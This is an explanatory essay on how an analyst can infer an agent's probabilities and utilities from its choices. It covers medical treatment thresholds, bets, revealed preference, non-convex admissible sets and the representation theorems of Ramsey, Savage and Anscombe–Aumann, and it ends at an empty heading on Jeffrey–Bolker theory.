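# Inferring an agent's probabilities and utilities from its decisions and its reported calculations

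## What is being inferred, and from what?

An agent that has to choose without knowing all the facts needs, in effect, some view of how likely each possibility is and how good or bad each result would be. Decision theorists express the first as probabilities and the second as utilities. An outside observer sees only the choice, and much work in decision theory, economics and philosophy is about how much of the agent's probabilities and utilities one can infer from it.

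A doctor examines a patient with a cough and a fever and prescribes antibiotics for pneumonia. The doctor does not say how likely pneumonia is, or how bad it would be to send home a patient who has it. The prescription still carries some information, because a doctor who thought pneumonia nearly impossible and the drug dangerous would not have written it. The analyst is the person who tries to infer the doctor's probabilities and utilities from the prescription.

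### The parts of a decision

The standard description of such a decision, for example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, has three parts. A state is a way the world might be that the agent is uncertain about and does not choose, such as the patient having pneumonia or not having it. An act is an option open to the agent, here treating or not treating. An outcome is what results from an act in a given state.

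| | Patient is ill | Patient is not ill |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | illness treated | needless treatment |
| Do not treat | missed case | healthy patient left alone |

For the analyst's purposes an act simply is its row in the table, the list of outcomes it gives in each state.

The outcomes and states in such a table must be chosen with care. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, gave the example of someone going on a picnic who can afford either a bathing suit or a tennis racket. If owning the racket counts as the outcome, its value seems to depend on where the picnic is. Savage replied that the outcomes are a swim with friends, an afternoon on a hot beach with a useless new racket, and so on. For an example involving states, suppose a patient has already had one blood clot and the doctor is considering a drug to prevent another. "The patient will have a second clot" should not be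 a state, because its probability depends on whether the doctor prescribes the drug. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, point out that treating it as a state counts the clot twice, once in the probabilities and once in the utilities. They instead take the patient's predisposition as certain and ask how high the risk of a second clot must be before the drug is worth its harms.

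With the table in place, the agent's probability for a state s is a number p(s) between 0 and 1, and these numbers add up to 1 across the states. The utility u(a,s) is a number for how good the outcome of act a is in state s. The expected utility of an act is the average of its utilities, weighted by the probabilities:

EU(a) = Σ p(s)u(a,s)

According to expected utility theory, a rational agent picks an act with the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia has an example in which an agent decides whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. The utilities are 5 for staying dry but carrying the umbrella, 0 for getting wet, and 10 for staying dry with free hands. Taking the umbrella gives a utility of 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the agent should take it.

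The analyst works in the opposite direction, from a known act to the probabilities and utilities that would make it the best choice. A probability–utility pair is one probability distribution and one utility function that the analyst proposes together to explain the agent's choices.

For the doctor, the arithmetic reduces to two numbers. Write p for the probability of pneumonia. The odds of pneumonia are o = p/(1 − p), the probability that the patient has it divided by the probability that the patient does not. The cost ratio k is the harm of missing a case divided by the harm of treating one needlessly, where each harm is the difference in utility between the wrong act and the right act in that state. Treating has at least as high an expected utility as not treating exactly when

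o × k ≥ 1

or, in terms of probability, when p is at least 1/(1 + k). Medical researchers know this as the threshold model, and Djulbegovic and colleagues trace it to the physicians Pauker and Kassirer. The worse a missed case is relative to a needless treatment, the less likely the illness has to be before treatment makes sense.

### Why the scale of utility is arbitrary

Utilities must represent the spacing between outcomes as well as their order. In the umbrella example, changing the utilities from 5, 0 and 10 to 4, 2 and 8 keeps the three outcomes in the same order but reverses the advice. Taking the umbrella now gives 4, and leaving it gives 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4.

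The unit and zero point of a utility scale are arbitrary. If the analyst multiplies every utility by the same positive number and then adds the same constant to each, the ranking of acts does not change. Doubling the original umbrella utilities and adding 3 turns the expected utilities of 5 and 4 into 13 and 11, so taking the umbrella still has the higher expected utility. Similarly, Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zero points and degree sizes, but if one temperature difference is twice another in Celsius, it is also twice the other in Fahrenheit.

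A utility of −40 for a missed case means nothing until at least two other outcomes have utilities as well. Ratios of utility differences stay the same under any change of scale. The cost ratio k is one of these, so it is a sensible thing to infer. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, if utility measures one person's preferences, there is no clear way to say that an outcome is worse for Alice than for Bob. The analyst can still say that Alice's cost ratio is higher than Bob's, since that only compares how each of them trades one error against the other.

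Probabilities normally can't be rescaled this way, because they must add up to 1. In the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's version of the theory, however, the permitted rescalings transform probabilities and utilities jointly, so they can change the probabilities too.

### What "implicit" means

*How do physicians decide to treat*, an empirical study of the threshold model, notes that in everyday practice doctors often use intuition to judge both how likely a disease is and how the benefits and harms of treatment balance. It gives the example of a physician who prescribes antibiotics for a sore throat because a streptococcal infection seems likely enough.

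Calling the doctor's probabilities and utilities implicit is a claim about the pattern of the doctor's choices. Suppose a doctor treats every sore throat with more than a one in four chance of being streptococcal and none with less. That doctor acts as if the cost ratio were 3, whether or not the doctor has ever compared the two harms. The encyclopedia article *Decision Theory* similarly says that rational agents act as if they maximise expected utility and need not have the concept. The inferred numbers may or may not match anything the agent believes or wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* mention the possibility of an agent whose preferences are perfectly orderly but disconnected from its real beliefs and desires.

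The inference also assumes that the agent's choices at least roughly fit the theory. It therefore relies on reading Savage's postulates as a prediction of how people behave. Savage thought this reading "crude and shallow", though practical in limited domains. He also read the postulates as a standard of consistency, and mainly wanted them to check his own decisions.

### Three kinds of evidence

The analyst may have choices that the agent made anyway, choices that the analyst arranged, or the agent's own statements.

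Choices of the first kind, such as a clinic's prescriptions or a household's purchases, have the advantage that something was at stake. But the analyst cannot control which choices arise, and the most informative cases may never occur. Even a perfectly clear record does not show whether a person who took act f when g was also available preferred f or was indifferent between them.

To help distinguish indifference from preference, Savage considered attaching a small bonus to one of two acts, f and g. If the person is indifferent, any bonus on g should lead them to choose g, but if they really prefer f, they should still choose f when the bonus is small enough. He admitted that the test begs the question to some extent, because the tester must already know what counts as a small bonus for this person, which is a fact about the person's utilities.

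The alternative is to ask people what they prefer. Savage thought it very important that decisions between acts, not answers to introspective questions, should determine what a person prefers, at least in principle. Medical researchers have been more willing to ask, and have sometimes used both methods.

*Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* (Jacobs, Keter and colleagues, 2023) reports a study of postgraduate students, nearly all of them medically qualified. In one scenario, they considered whether to start the longer and more toxic treatment for drug-resistant tuberculosis when the resistance is uncertain. The students listed the harms of each kind of mistake and divided 100 points among them. The share of points given to needless treatment equals the probability at which treatment becomes worthwhile, and it came out at just over 50%. Some of the same groups also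 read descriptions of patients and decided whether to treat them. They started treating when the probability of resistance was about 36%. So the students rated the two mistakes as about equally bad, but chose as if missing a case were nearly 1.8 times as bad as treating needlessly.

The figure of 36% depends on probabilities that four tuberculosis experts assigned to the cases, rather than the students' own. If the students thought the odds of resistance were a little under twice what the experts thought, their choices agree with their statements. The students may therefore have weighed harms differently once they had a patient in front of them, even on paper, or they may have held different beliefs from the experts about resistance, or both.

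Statements can also conflict with one another. *Intuitive weights of harm for therapeutic decision making in smear-negative pulmonary Tuberculosis* covers 242 physicians in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh. The physicians rated the harm of leaving tuberculosis untreated and the harm of treating it unnecessarily on a ten-point scale. The median ratio of the first harm to the second was 3, which implies treating once the probability of tuberculosis reaches 25%. When the researchers calculated the ratio from the physicians' own estimates of what would happen to patients, it was 33, which implies treating at about 3%. Adding the physicians' regret over an unjustified death raised it to 48. The rating scale and the calculation seem to measure different things, since the elevenfold gap between the first two figures is hard to attribute to noise. An analyst who wants to use what agents say therefore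 has to decide which to believe.

### Bets and purchases

The idea of inferring beliefs from choices developed in the 1920s and 1930s. According to Galavotti, in *The notion of subjective probability*, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey treated probability as a person's degree of belief in "Truth and Probability", written in 1926 and published in 1931, after his death. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti defined probability in a similar way in lectures in Paris in 1935. Both connected belief to betting. In a 1929 note, *Probability and Partial Belief*, Ramsey moved away from a psychological reading and treated probability as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility. Savage, an American statistician, built a full theory of choice under uncertainty on this approach in 1954. Economists had meanwhile started from preferences. In 1938 Paul Samuelson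 proposed to study what consumers buy and to free the theory "from any vestigial traces of the utility concept" (quoted in the economist Alan Isaac's lecture notes). If a shopper buys one basket of goods when another was affordable, the purchase reveals a preference for the first. By 1947 Samuelson allowed that the two approaches could complement each other. Hands (2014), in *Paul Samuelson and Revealed Preference Theory*, argues that "revealed preference" has since come to cover a family of sharply different theories.

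In its simplest form, each method infers either probabilities or utilities by assuming the other. Someone who will pay up to 30 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains behaves like someone who gives rain a probability of 0.3, provided that every cent matters equally to them. Daniel Bernoulli saw in 1738 that this condition can fail. It makes sense for a rich man to pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of 20,000, but not for a pauper, so an analyst would be wrong to interpret the pauper's refusal as doubt about the odds. The prize can also be worth more in one state of the world than in another, as one reader objected in the discussion under the online essay *Knightian Uncertainty from a Bayesian perspective*.

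Inferring people's preferences from their purchases requires assuming that they know what they are buying. Someone who turns down a cheap used car may dislike the car or may suspect that the gearbox is faulty, and the decision alone doesn't show which.

### One observation, two unknowns

In the doctor's case, the analyst cannot assume either quantity. If the doctor maximises expected utility, the prescription shows only that the odds of pneumonia times the cost ratio, o × k, is at least 1. A doctor who puts the odds at only 1 to 9 but thinks a missed case is twenty times as bad as a needless prescription will treat. So will a doctor who thinks pneumonia is more likely than not and considers the two mistakes equally bad. The choice therefore determines neither the odds nor the cost ratio, but it does rule out low odds combined with a low cost ratio.

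In general, choices constrain probabilities and utilities jointly, even where they fix neither. Ramsey and Savage each described conditions under which a rich enough set of choices would determine both, but an ordinary record of behaviour rarely meets them. Another exchange under *Knightian Uncertainty from a Bayesian perspective* gives the example of a man who starves to death because he believes that people are trying to poison him. Someone who saw only the untouched food could not tell whether he feared poison or wanted to die. They could rule out the possibility that he wanted to live, trusted the food and had no other reason to refuse it. If his family know that he wanted to live and was not fasting for some cause, they can infer that he thought poison quite likely.

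## What does a choice rule out?

An agent who picks act a when act b was available gives the analyst one inequality. If the agent maximises expected utility, a must have at least as high an expected utility as b. Subtracting one sum from the other gives

Σ p(s)[u(a,s) − u(b,s)] ≥ 0

The bracket is the advantage of a over b in state s, which can be negative, and the sum weights these advantages by the probabilities of the states. The analyst can discard every probability–utility pair that makes the sum negative. If the agent turned down several acts, there is one such inequality for each of them. The admissible set contains the pairs that satisfy the inequalities from all the observed choices.

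How useful the inequality is depends on what the analyst already knows. Take the umbrella example again, with a utility of 0 for getting wet, 5 for staying dry with the umbrella, and f for staying dry with free hands. An agent who takes the umbrella shows that

(1 − p) × f ≤ 5

where p is the probability of rain. If the analyst knows that f is 10, then p must be at least 0.5. If the analyst knows instead that p is 0.6, then f can be at most 12.5. In both cases the inequality is linear, meaning that the analyst only has to multiply the unknowns by known numbers and add them up. A linear inequality cuts the space of possibilities along a flat boundary and keeps one side. When the analyst knows neither p nor f, the inequality multiplies one unknown by the other. Mathematicians call it bilinear, and its boundary is curved. An agent who values free hands at 50 would still take the umbrella if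 the probability of rain were 0.95.

### The doctor, a test and some bets

As before, treating is best for the doctor when the odds of pneumonia times the cost ratio, o × k, is at least 1. Suppose the doctor orders a test and does not treat while waiting for it. That choice shows that o × k is at most 1. The result comes back positive, which triples the odds, and the doctor now treats, so 3 × o × k is at least 1. Together, the two choices give

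1/3 ≤ o × k ≤ 1

with o still standing for the odds before the test.

A doctor with odds of 1 to 9 and a cost ratio of 6 fits this record, since the product is 2/3. So does a doctor with even odds and a cost ratio of 2/3. These two would also agree about every other test. To see why, take logarithms:

−log 3 ≤ log o + log k ≤ 0

By Bayes' theorem, a test result multiplies the odds of illness by the number of times more often ill patients get that result than healthy ones. It therefore adds a known amount to log o, and the doctor treats if the sum of that amount, log o and log k is above zero. If the doctor would also treat after a weaker result that only doubles the odds, the lower limit on o × k rises from 1/3 to 1/2. With enough tests the analyst could work out o × k almost exactly but would still know nothing about o or k separately, because for any odds there is a cost ratio that gives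 the same product.

To separate them, the analyst needs a choice that depends on only one of the two, such as a bet. Before the test, someone offers the doctor a bet that pays $4 if the patient turns out to have pneumonia and costs $1 if not. As with the earlier bet on rain, assume that every dollar matters equally to the doctor and is worth the same whether or not the patient is ill. If the doctor accepts, 4p − (1 − p) is at least 0, so the odds are at least 0.25. If the doctor then refuses a bet that pays $2 and costs $1, the odds are at most 0.5. The doctor's probability of pneumonia is therefore between 20% and 33%.

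The bets do not involve k, but they narrow it down by limiting the odds. Since k is the product divided by the odds, its smallest possible value is (1/3)/0.5 = 2/3 and its largest is 1/0.25 = 4. This range includes values on both sides of 1, so it doesn't settle whether the doctor considers a missed case worse than a needless treatment. If the doctor also turned down $3 against $1, the odds would be at most 1/3 and k would be at least 1, which means the doctor considers a missed case at least as bad as a needless treatment.

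Without that extra refusal, the odds can be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.5 and the cost ratio anywhere from 2/3 to 4, but not every combination fits the choices. A doctor with odds of 0.5 and a cost ratio of 4, for example, would have treated before the test. At odds of 0.5, the cost ratio has to be between 2/3 and 2, and at odds of 0.25 it has to be between 4/3 and 4. Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, notes that combining separate ranges freely is common in practice because people often assess probabilities and utilities independently, but that the axioms of choice give no compelling justification for it.

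### Why the middle of the admissible set may be empty

An analyst who averages admissible pairs can get a pair that the choice rules out. Taken alone, the doctor's decision not to treat before the test fits a probability of 0.5 with a cost ratio of 1, and also a probability of 0.1 with a cost ratio of 9. Under either pair, o × k is exactly 1, so the doctor is indifferent and not treating is acceptable. The average of the two pairs is a probability of 0.3 with a cost ratio of 5. The odds are then 3/7 and o × k is about 2.1, so a doctor with these numbers would have treated.

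This admissible set is not convex, because it does not contain the whole straight line between every two of its points. This is partly due to the choice of scale. Averaging the two values of k fixes the harm of a needless treatment at 1 in both pairs. If the analyst instead splits 100 points of harm between the two mistakes, the first pair gives 50 points to a missed case and the second gives 90. The average is 70, so k is 7/3, and a doctor with a probability of 0.3 is again exactly indifferent.

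But this doesn't work in general. Suppose the doctor declines to treat even after the positive test that triples the odds. A probability of 0.5 with 25 points for a missed case barely fits that decision, and so does a probability of 0.1 with 75 points. Their average is a probability of 0.3 with 50 points for each of the two mistakes. The test would raise 0.3 to about 0.56, and a doctor who thinks the mistakes are equally bad would then treat.

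Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane's *A Representation of Partially Ordered Preferences* (1995) gives a much more extreme result, first published in 1989. Suppose two agents have different probabilities and different utilities, and an analyst has a complete list of the cases in which both strictly prefer one act to another. The acts may have lotteries with known chances as their outcomes. If there are at least two prizes that both agents rank the same way, the only probability–utility pairs that agree with the whole list are the two agents' own, which rules out any compromise between them.

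A numerical example from the same paper shows how a compromise fails. There are two states and three prizes. The worst prize has utility 0 and the best has utility 1. The first agent gives state 1 a probability of 0.1 and the middle prize a utility of 0.1. For the second agent, these numbers are 0.3 and 0.4. The example compares two acts, f and g, where any chance not listed goes to the worst prize.

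| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| f | 50% chance of the middle prize, 25% chance of the best | 2% chance of the best prize |
| g | worst prize for certain | 50% chance of the middle prize |

| | Expected utility of f | Expected utility of g |
|---|---|---|
| First agent (0.1, 0.1) | 0.048 | 0.045 |
| Second agent (0.3, 0.4) | 0.149 | 0.140 |
| Average of the two (0.2, 0.25) | 0.091 | 0.100 |

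Both agents prefer f, but an agent halfway between them would prefer g. The theorem implies that every other compromise fails in some comparison of this kind.

The theorem assumes an infinitely long list, and a finite one would leave some room around each agent's pair. But a short list can also produce a set that is not convex. Seidenfeld and colleagues describe an agent with three states and a middle prize of unknown utility u, who reports six strict preferences. These amount to

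½p₃u < p₁ < p₃u < p₂ < p₃ < u < ½(1 + p₃)

One admissible pair has u = 0.415 and a probability of 0.293 for state 1 if state 3 is ruled out. Another has u = 0.455 and a probability of 0.379 for state 1 under the same condition. The point halfway between these pairs violates the inequalities.

The same example shows that a record can rule out more than is obvious from reading it. Clearly u must be above 1/3, since it is larger than p₃, the largest of the three probabilities. But u must also be above 0.41. Both p₂ and p₃ are below u, and p₁ is below u², so the probabilities can only add up to 1 if 2u + u² is more than 1. The agent would therefore have to prefer the middle prize to a 40% chance of the best one, even though the record doesn't include that choice.

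Nau explains where the odd shapes come from and how to compute them. He treats each product of a probability and a utility as a single unknown. Each observed preference is then a linear constraint on these products, so a finite list of preferences gives a convex shape with flat faces. But most points in that shape do not correspond to one probability distribution and one utility function. Halfway between the products of the two agents above, state 1 has a probability of 0.2, but the middle prize is worth 0.325 in state 1 and 0.231 in state 2. To fit the shared preferences, a compromise agent would have to value the same prize differently depending on the state.

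The analyst first finds the convex shape and then keeps only the points where each prize has the same utility in every state. If no points remain, no probability–utility pair rationalises the record. The second step can change the conclusions. In one of Nau's examples, an agent's stated preferences and the usual axioms guarantee only that a particular act has an expected utility of at least 0.5. Among the probability–utility pairs that fit the same preferences, its lowest expected utility is about 0.564.

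### When the analyst knows one of the two

These difficulties disappear if the analyst knows either the probabilities or the utilities. As Seidenfeld and colleagues point out, the admissible values of the other then form a convex set, which means that any average of admissible values is also admissible. The analyst can then use linear programming, a fast, standard method for finding the largest or smallest value of a quantity under linear constraints.

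*Nonparametric inference of prior probabilities from Bayes-optimal behavior* (Paninski, 2005) uses this to recover beliefs in perception experiments. In a typical experiment, a subject watches a short, blurry film of a moving object and estimates its speed. The estimate depends on the film and on the subject's prior, the probability they gave to each speed before watching. The method assumes that the experimenter knows the loss function, which is how bad each size of error is for the subject, and the likelihood, which is how probable each film is at each true speed.

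Each estimate the subject gives then rules out every prior under which some other estimate would have had a lower expected loss. This is the inequality from the start of the section, with estimates as acts and speeds as states. Usually many priors remain, and Paninski warns that with little data even highly implausible ones can fit well. One can choose the smoothest remaining prior, or require the subject's answers to have a lower expected loss than the alternatives by some margin, and raise the margin until only one prior is left. If even the best prior needs a negative margin, no prior makes all the answers optimal, and the assumption that the subject is optimal must be wrong.

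Paninski tried a version of the method on a simulated subject who watches coin flips and keeps estimating the chance of tails. The subject's prior had two peaks, because it expected coins to be biased one way or the other. With squared error as the loss, the best estimate is the average of the subject's current beliefs, so each answer gives an equation instead of an inequality. After 150 flips, the method had recovered both peaks and could track how the subject's beliefs had changed. This shows that the method works when its assumptions hold, but a simulation cannot show whether real subjects have the loss function the experimenter assumes. Paninski left estimating the loss and the prior together for future work.

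Later research suggests that even knowing the loss function is not enough to infer the prior if the likelihood is uncertain. *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors* (2024) reports that behaviour barely distinguishes a subject with a vague prior and noisy senses from one with a sharper prior and sharper senses. Behaviour depends mostly on the relative weight the subject gives to prior and senses, which stays the same if both become less precise together. The doctor's odds and cost ratio can offset each other in much the same way. *PriorProbe* (2026) describes the same problem as a central limitation of inferring priors from behaviour.

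*Estimating Private Beliefs of Bayesian Agents Based on Observed Decisions* (Mattila, Lourenço and colleagues, 2019) studies agents who choose an amount rather than one of a few options. Its main example is an investor who divides money among several assets while unsure of the market's condition. The analyst knows how each asset tends to perform in each condition and how much the investor dislikes risk, and wants to infer the probability the investor assigns to each condition.

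Choices like these can be much more informative than the doctor's. If the investor holds some of two assets, moving a dollar from one to the other must make no difference to the risk-adjusted return, or the investor would have moved it. That gives the analyst an equation, whereas the doctor's decision only shows which side of a threshold the odds are on. If the investor holds none of an asset, the analyst learns only that buying a little of it would not have helped. The investor might have wanted to bet against the asset, by a little or a lot, but the example's rules don't allow it.

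Mattila and colleagues prove exactly which beliefs fit a given portfolio and use linear programming to find the highest and lowest probability that each market condition could have. The portfolio identifies the investor's beliefs if and only if these two probabilities are equal for every condition. In a simulated market with three assets and three conditions, one portfolio constrained by the ban on negative holdings fitted a whole line of beliefs, while another fitted only the true beliefs.

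For the second portfolio, they also added random errors of 5% and then 10% to the analyst's figures for expected returns and risk, and the estimated beliefs stayed close to the true ones. This is encouraging, but they did not test errors in the analyst's view of how much the investor dislikes risk, the part of the utility function that is hardest to observe. A cautious investor and a pessimistic one may both keep their money in safe assets, so an analyst who misjudges the investor's dislike of risk could mistake caution for pessimism.

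### Which choices reveal the most

Some choices rule out far more than others, and people seem to have a good sense of which. Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2011), in *Evaluating the inverse decision-making approach to preference learning*, tested this with choices between bags of candy. The chooser knows what is in each bag, so only the utilities are unknown. Suppose someone takes a bag containing only candy X and leaves a bag containing A, B, C and D. If the value of a bag is the sum of the values of its candies, then

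u(X) ≥ u(A) + u(B) + u(C) + u(D)

which excludes a great deal if all candies are worth something. Someone who takes X, A, B and C and leaves D reveals very little about X, because almost anyone would do the same. And if every bag contains X, its utility cancels out of the inequality and the choice reveals nothing about it.

The researchers gave 43 students a set of 47 cards, each showing one such choice, and asked them to rank the cards by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked X. They compared the rankings with a model that starts with a range of possible utilities and updates it after each choice. In the model, people usually, but not always, choose the option with the highest utility, so a choice makes an unlikely pair of utilities less probable but doesn't exclude it.

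In a later paper, *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (2017), they illustrate the model with candies that are each worth either 1 or 2, with an average of 1.40 before any choice. The average for X after different choices is:

| Bag chosen | Bags left | Average utility of X |
|---|---|---|
| X | A; B | 1.56 |
| X | A | 1.51 |
| X and A | B | 1.45 |
| X and A | X and B | 1.40 |

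On the 47 cards, the model's ranking differed from the students' average ranking by 2.3 places per card. Two simpler rules did worse. Ranking the choices by how surprising they were gave an average error of 7.0 places. This rule goes wrong when someone picks one of four bags that all contain X, because the choice is fairly improbable but gives no evidence about whether they like X. Ranking the choices by how likely they would be for someone whose favourite was X gave an average error of 17.8 places. This rule goes wrong when there is only one bag, because the person is certain to choose it whatever they like.

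Another 42 students ranked the same choices with electric shocks in place of candies, and judged how well the chooser tolerated shock X. They agreed less with one another than the students in the candy version had. One difficulty is that someone who accepts four shocks to avoid a single different one must find all four fairly tolerable, but the choice doesn't show which of the four they mind least. Jern and colleagues found that a group of 8 ranked the choices mostly by how tolerable X seemed in itself, and a group of 12 by how likely X was to be the most tolerable shock. Others fitted neither pattern.

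These experiments show that people's judgements resemble the model's, at least for candy. They cannot show that the judgements are correct, because the choosers were imaginary and had no real preferences. There is some evidence that observers expect too much consistency. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) found that language models implicitly assume people decide more rationally than they do, as people also assume about each other. An observer who makes this mistake, whether a person or a language model, will treat a careless choice as strong evidence and rule out preferences that the chooser really has.

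## When would choices settle the probabilities and utilities completely?

If an agent has a preference between every pair of acts, including acts that nobody will ever offer, and the analyst knows all of these preferences, they can be enough to settle the agent's probabilities and utilities. Several results, called representation theorems, show that such preferences can determine a single probability distribution and a single utility function, apart from the arbitrary unit and zero point of the utility scale. The theorems differ in which acts they include, and this affects how much the analyst can infer.

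### Ramsey's method

The earlier bets on pneumonia measured the doctor's probability correctly only if every dollar mattered equally to the doctor. Ramsey's "Truth and Probability" avoids that assumption by measuring utilities first.

The analyst begins with a proposition that the agent does not care about in itself, which Ramsey called ethically neutral. For most people, "this stranger's phone number ends in an odd digit" would do. The analyst then checks whether the agent treats it as even odds, using two prizes that the agent does not value equally, such as a bicycle and a pen. One bet gives the bicycle if the digit is odd and the pen if it is even. The other bet swaps the prizes. If q is the agent's probability that the digit is odd, indifference between the bets means that

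q × u(bicycle) + (1 − q) × u(pen) = q × u(pen) + (1 − q) × u(bicycle)

This simplifies to (2q − 1)[u(bicycle) − u(pen)] = 0. Since the two utilities differ, q must be 1/2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* derives the same result.

The weather would be a poor choice of proposition. Suppose the pen is worth nothing to the agent and the bicycle is worth half as much on a wet day as on a dry one. The agent would then be indifferent between the two bets if the probability of rain were 2/3, and the analyst would wrongly record that probability as 1/2.

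The analyst can use the even-odds proposition to space utilities equally. If the pen has a utility of 0 and the bicycle a utility of 1, a radio that the agent finds exactly as good as an even-odds bet between them has a utility of 1/2. A scarf that the agent finds exactly as good as an even-odds bet between the radio and the pen has a utility of 1/4. By continuing to eighths, sixteenths and so on, the analyst can find the utility of any outcome ranked between the pen and the bicycle as precisely as necessary.

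The analyst can now measure the agent's probability for any other proposition. Suppose the agent is indifferent between getting B for certain and a bet that gives A if the proposition is true and C if it is false. Then u(B) = p × u(A) + (1 − p) × u(C), and therefore

p = (u(B) − u(C))/(u(A) − u(C))

Changing the unit or zero point of the utility scale does not affect this fraction. Suppose the doctor finds the scarf exactly as good as a bet that gives the bicycle if the patient has pneumonia and the pen otherwise. The doctor's probability of pneumonia is then (0.25 − 0)/(1 − 0) = 0.25, so the odds o are 1/3. The doctor's earlier decisions about testing and treatment put o × k between 1/3 and 1, so the cost ratio k must be between 1 and 3.

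Ramsey did not fully prove that the method always works. In *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*, Elliott calls Ramsey's theorem "somewhat incomplete" and develops a version that does not need ethically neutral propositions.

### Savage's theorem

Savage published a full proof of a similar result in 1954. He counted every possible assignment of outcomes to states as an act and assumed the agent has preferences among all of them.

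Some of Savage's axioms let the analyst infer beliefs from bets. The agent must be able to compare any two acts, and its preferences must not run in a circle. If two acts have the same outcome in some states, the preference between them must not depend on what that shared outcome is. Savage called this the sure-thing principle. The agent must also rank outcomes the same way in every state it considers possible, and the size of a prize must not affect which of two events it would rather bet on. Finally, the agent must prefer at least one act to another.

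Savage defined event E as more likely than event F for an agent if the agent would rather stake a prize on E than on F. This only ranks events, so to get numbers he added an axiom that in effect requires events of arbitrarily small probability. *Decision Theory* suggests imagining repeated coin tosses. Ten tosses have 1,024 possible sequences, which we can suppose the agent considers equally likely. If the agent would rather bet on pneumonia than on any 256 of these sequences, but would rather bet on any 257 of them than on pneumonia, then the agent's probability of pneumonia is between 0.25 and 0.251. More tosses narrow the range further, and only one number fits all the comparisons.

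Once he had the probabilities, Savage could use an earlier theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which shows that suitably consistent preferences among lotteries with known chances determine utilities up to the choice of unit and zero point. The complete list therefore identifies both the probabilities and the utilities, provided that the utility of an outcome does not depend on the state. Savage's theorem needs infinitely many states, but Baccelli notes in *Expected Utility in 3D* (2021) that close variants work with finitely many states if the set of outcomes is rich enough.

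The list of acts is the weakest part of the theory. The doctor's table has two states and four outcomes, so there are sixteen acts by Savage's definition, but the doctor can perform only two of them. One of the others results in a missed case of pneumonia in both states, which is impossible because the patient doesn't have pneumonia in one of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar objection from Luce and Suppes. If total bliss for everyone is an outcome, Savage's theory requires an act that produces it in every state, including those in which a meteor has wiped out the human race.

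Describing outcomes more loosely would remove some of these absurd acts, but then the agent might not rank outcomes the same way in every state. *Decision Theory* gives the example of choosing between lemonade and cocoa for the weekend. Lemonade is better in hot weather, so the outcome has to be "lemonade in hot weather", and Savage's list must then include an act that produces lemonade in hot weather when it is cold. An analyst can never observe anyone choosing such an act, and could at most ask the agent to imagine it.

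Real people also violate the sure-thing principle. In a well-known example by the economist Maurice Allais, someone draws one of 100 tickets. *Decision Theory* uses these prizes:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| Lottery 2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Lottery 3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| Lottery 4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer lottery 2 to lottery 1 because lottery 2 guarantees $2,400, but they prefer lottery 3 to lottery 4. Within each comparison, the last column is the same for both lotteries. Without that column, lottery 1 is identical to lottery 3 and lottery 2 to lottery 4, so no probability–utility pair rationalises both preferences. The analyst could treat "nothing, after giving up a certain $2,400" as a different outcome from merely getting nothing. The preferences would then fit the theory, but the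 list would need even more impossible acts.

### Measuring with known chances

Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann found a shorter route in 1963. *About Subjective Probability* (Bastianello and Vergopoulos, 2023) describes their main idea as using known probabilities as a yardstick for unknown ones. Anscombe and Aumann compared the uncertain states to a horse race, where people must judge the chances for themselves. The outcome in each state is a ticket for a roulette wheel, whose chances everyone knows.

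They assumed that the agent maximises expected utility when the chances are known, that replacing an act's ticket in each state with one the agent likes at least as much never makes the act worse, and that the agent does not care whether the wheel spins before or after the race. Under these assumptions, if the agent isn't indifferent between all the prizes, its preferences determine a unique probability for each state and a utility function that is unique up to the choice of unit and zero point. A finite number of states is enough, because the wheel provides the fine distinctions for which Savage needed infinitely many states.

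This gives a simple way to measure a probability. The analyst offers the doctor a choice between a prize if the patient has pneumonia and the same prize if a wheel stops in a marked part of its rim. If the doctor chooses the wheel when half the rim is marked, the doctor's probability of pneumonia is at most 0.5. The analyst then marks less of the rim, and if the doctor is indifferent when a quarter is marked, the probability is 0.25. The value of the prize does not matter, since it is the same in both options. Even if the doctor never reports indifference, each choice can halve the remaining range, so seven choices would narrow it to less than one percentage point.

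The same approach works for utilities. Give a healthy patient left alone a utility of 1 and a missed case a utility of 0. Suppose the doctor finds a needless treatment exactly as good as a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst, and finds a treated illness exactly as good as a 45% chance of the best and a 55% chance of the worst. These outcomes then have utilities of 0.7 and 0.45, and the cost ratio is

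k = (0.45 − 0)/(1 − 0.7) = 1.5

With odds of 1/3, o × k is 0.5. This doctor would not treat before the test but would treat after a positive result that triples the odds. Both choices match the earlier record.

An analyst can easily offer the doctor real bets on whether a patient has pneumonia, but could not give the doctor a real 30% chance of missing a case, so the utilities would have to come from hypothetical questions. The doctor's answers may not match the doctor's decisions, as with the students in the tuberculosis study.

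The procedure can also go wrong if the doctor dislikes unknown chances. Bastianello and Vergopoulos mention Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 paradox, in which people prefer to bet on events with known probabilities. Such a doctor might consider a bet on pneumonia as good as a 20% chance on the wheel and a bet against pneumonia as good as a 70% chance. These add up to 90% rather than 100%, so no probability distribution fits the doctor's answers. An analyst who had asked only about the bet on pneumonia would have recorded 20% and missed the problem.

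### The Jeffrey–Bolker theory

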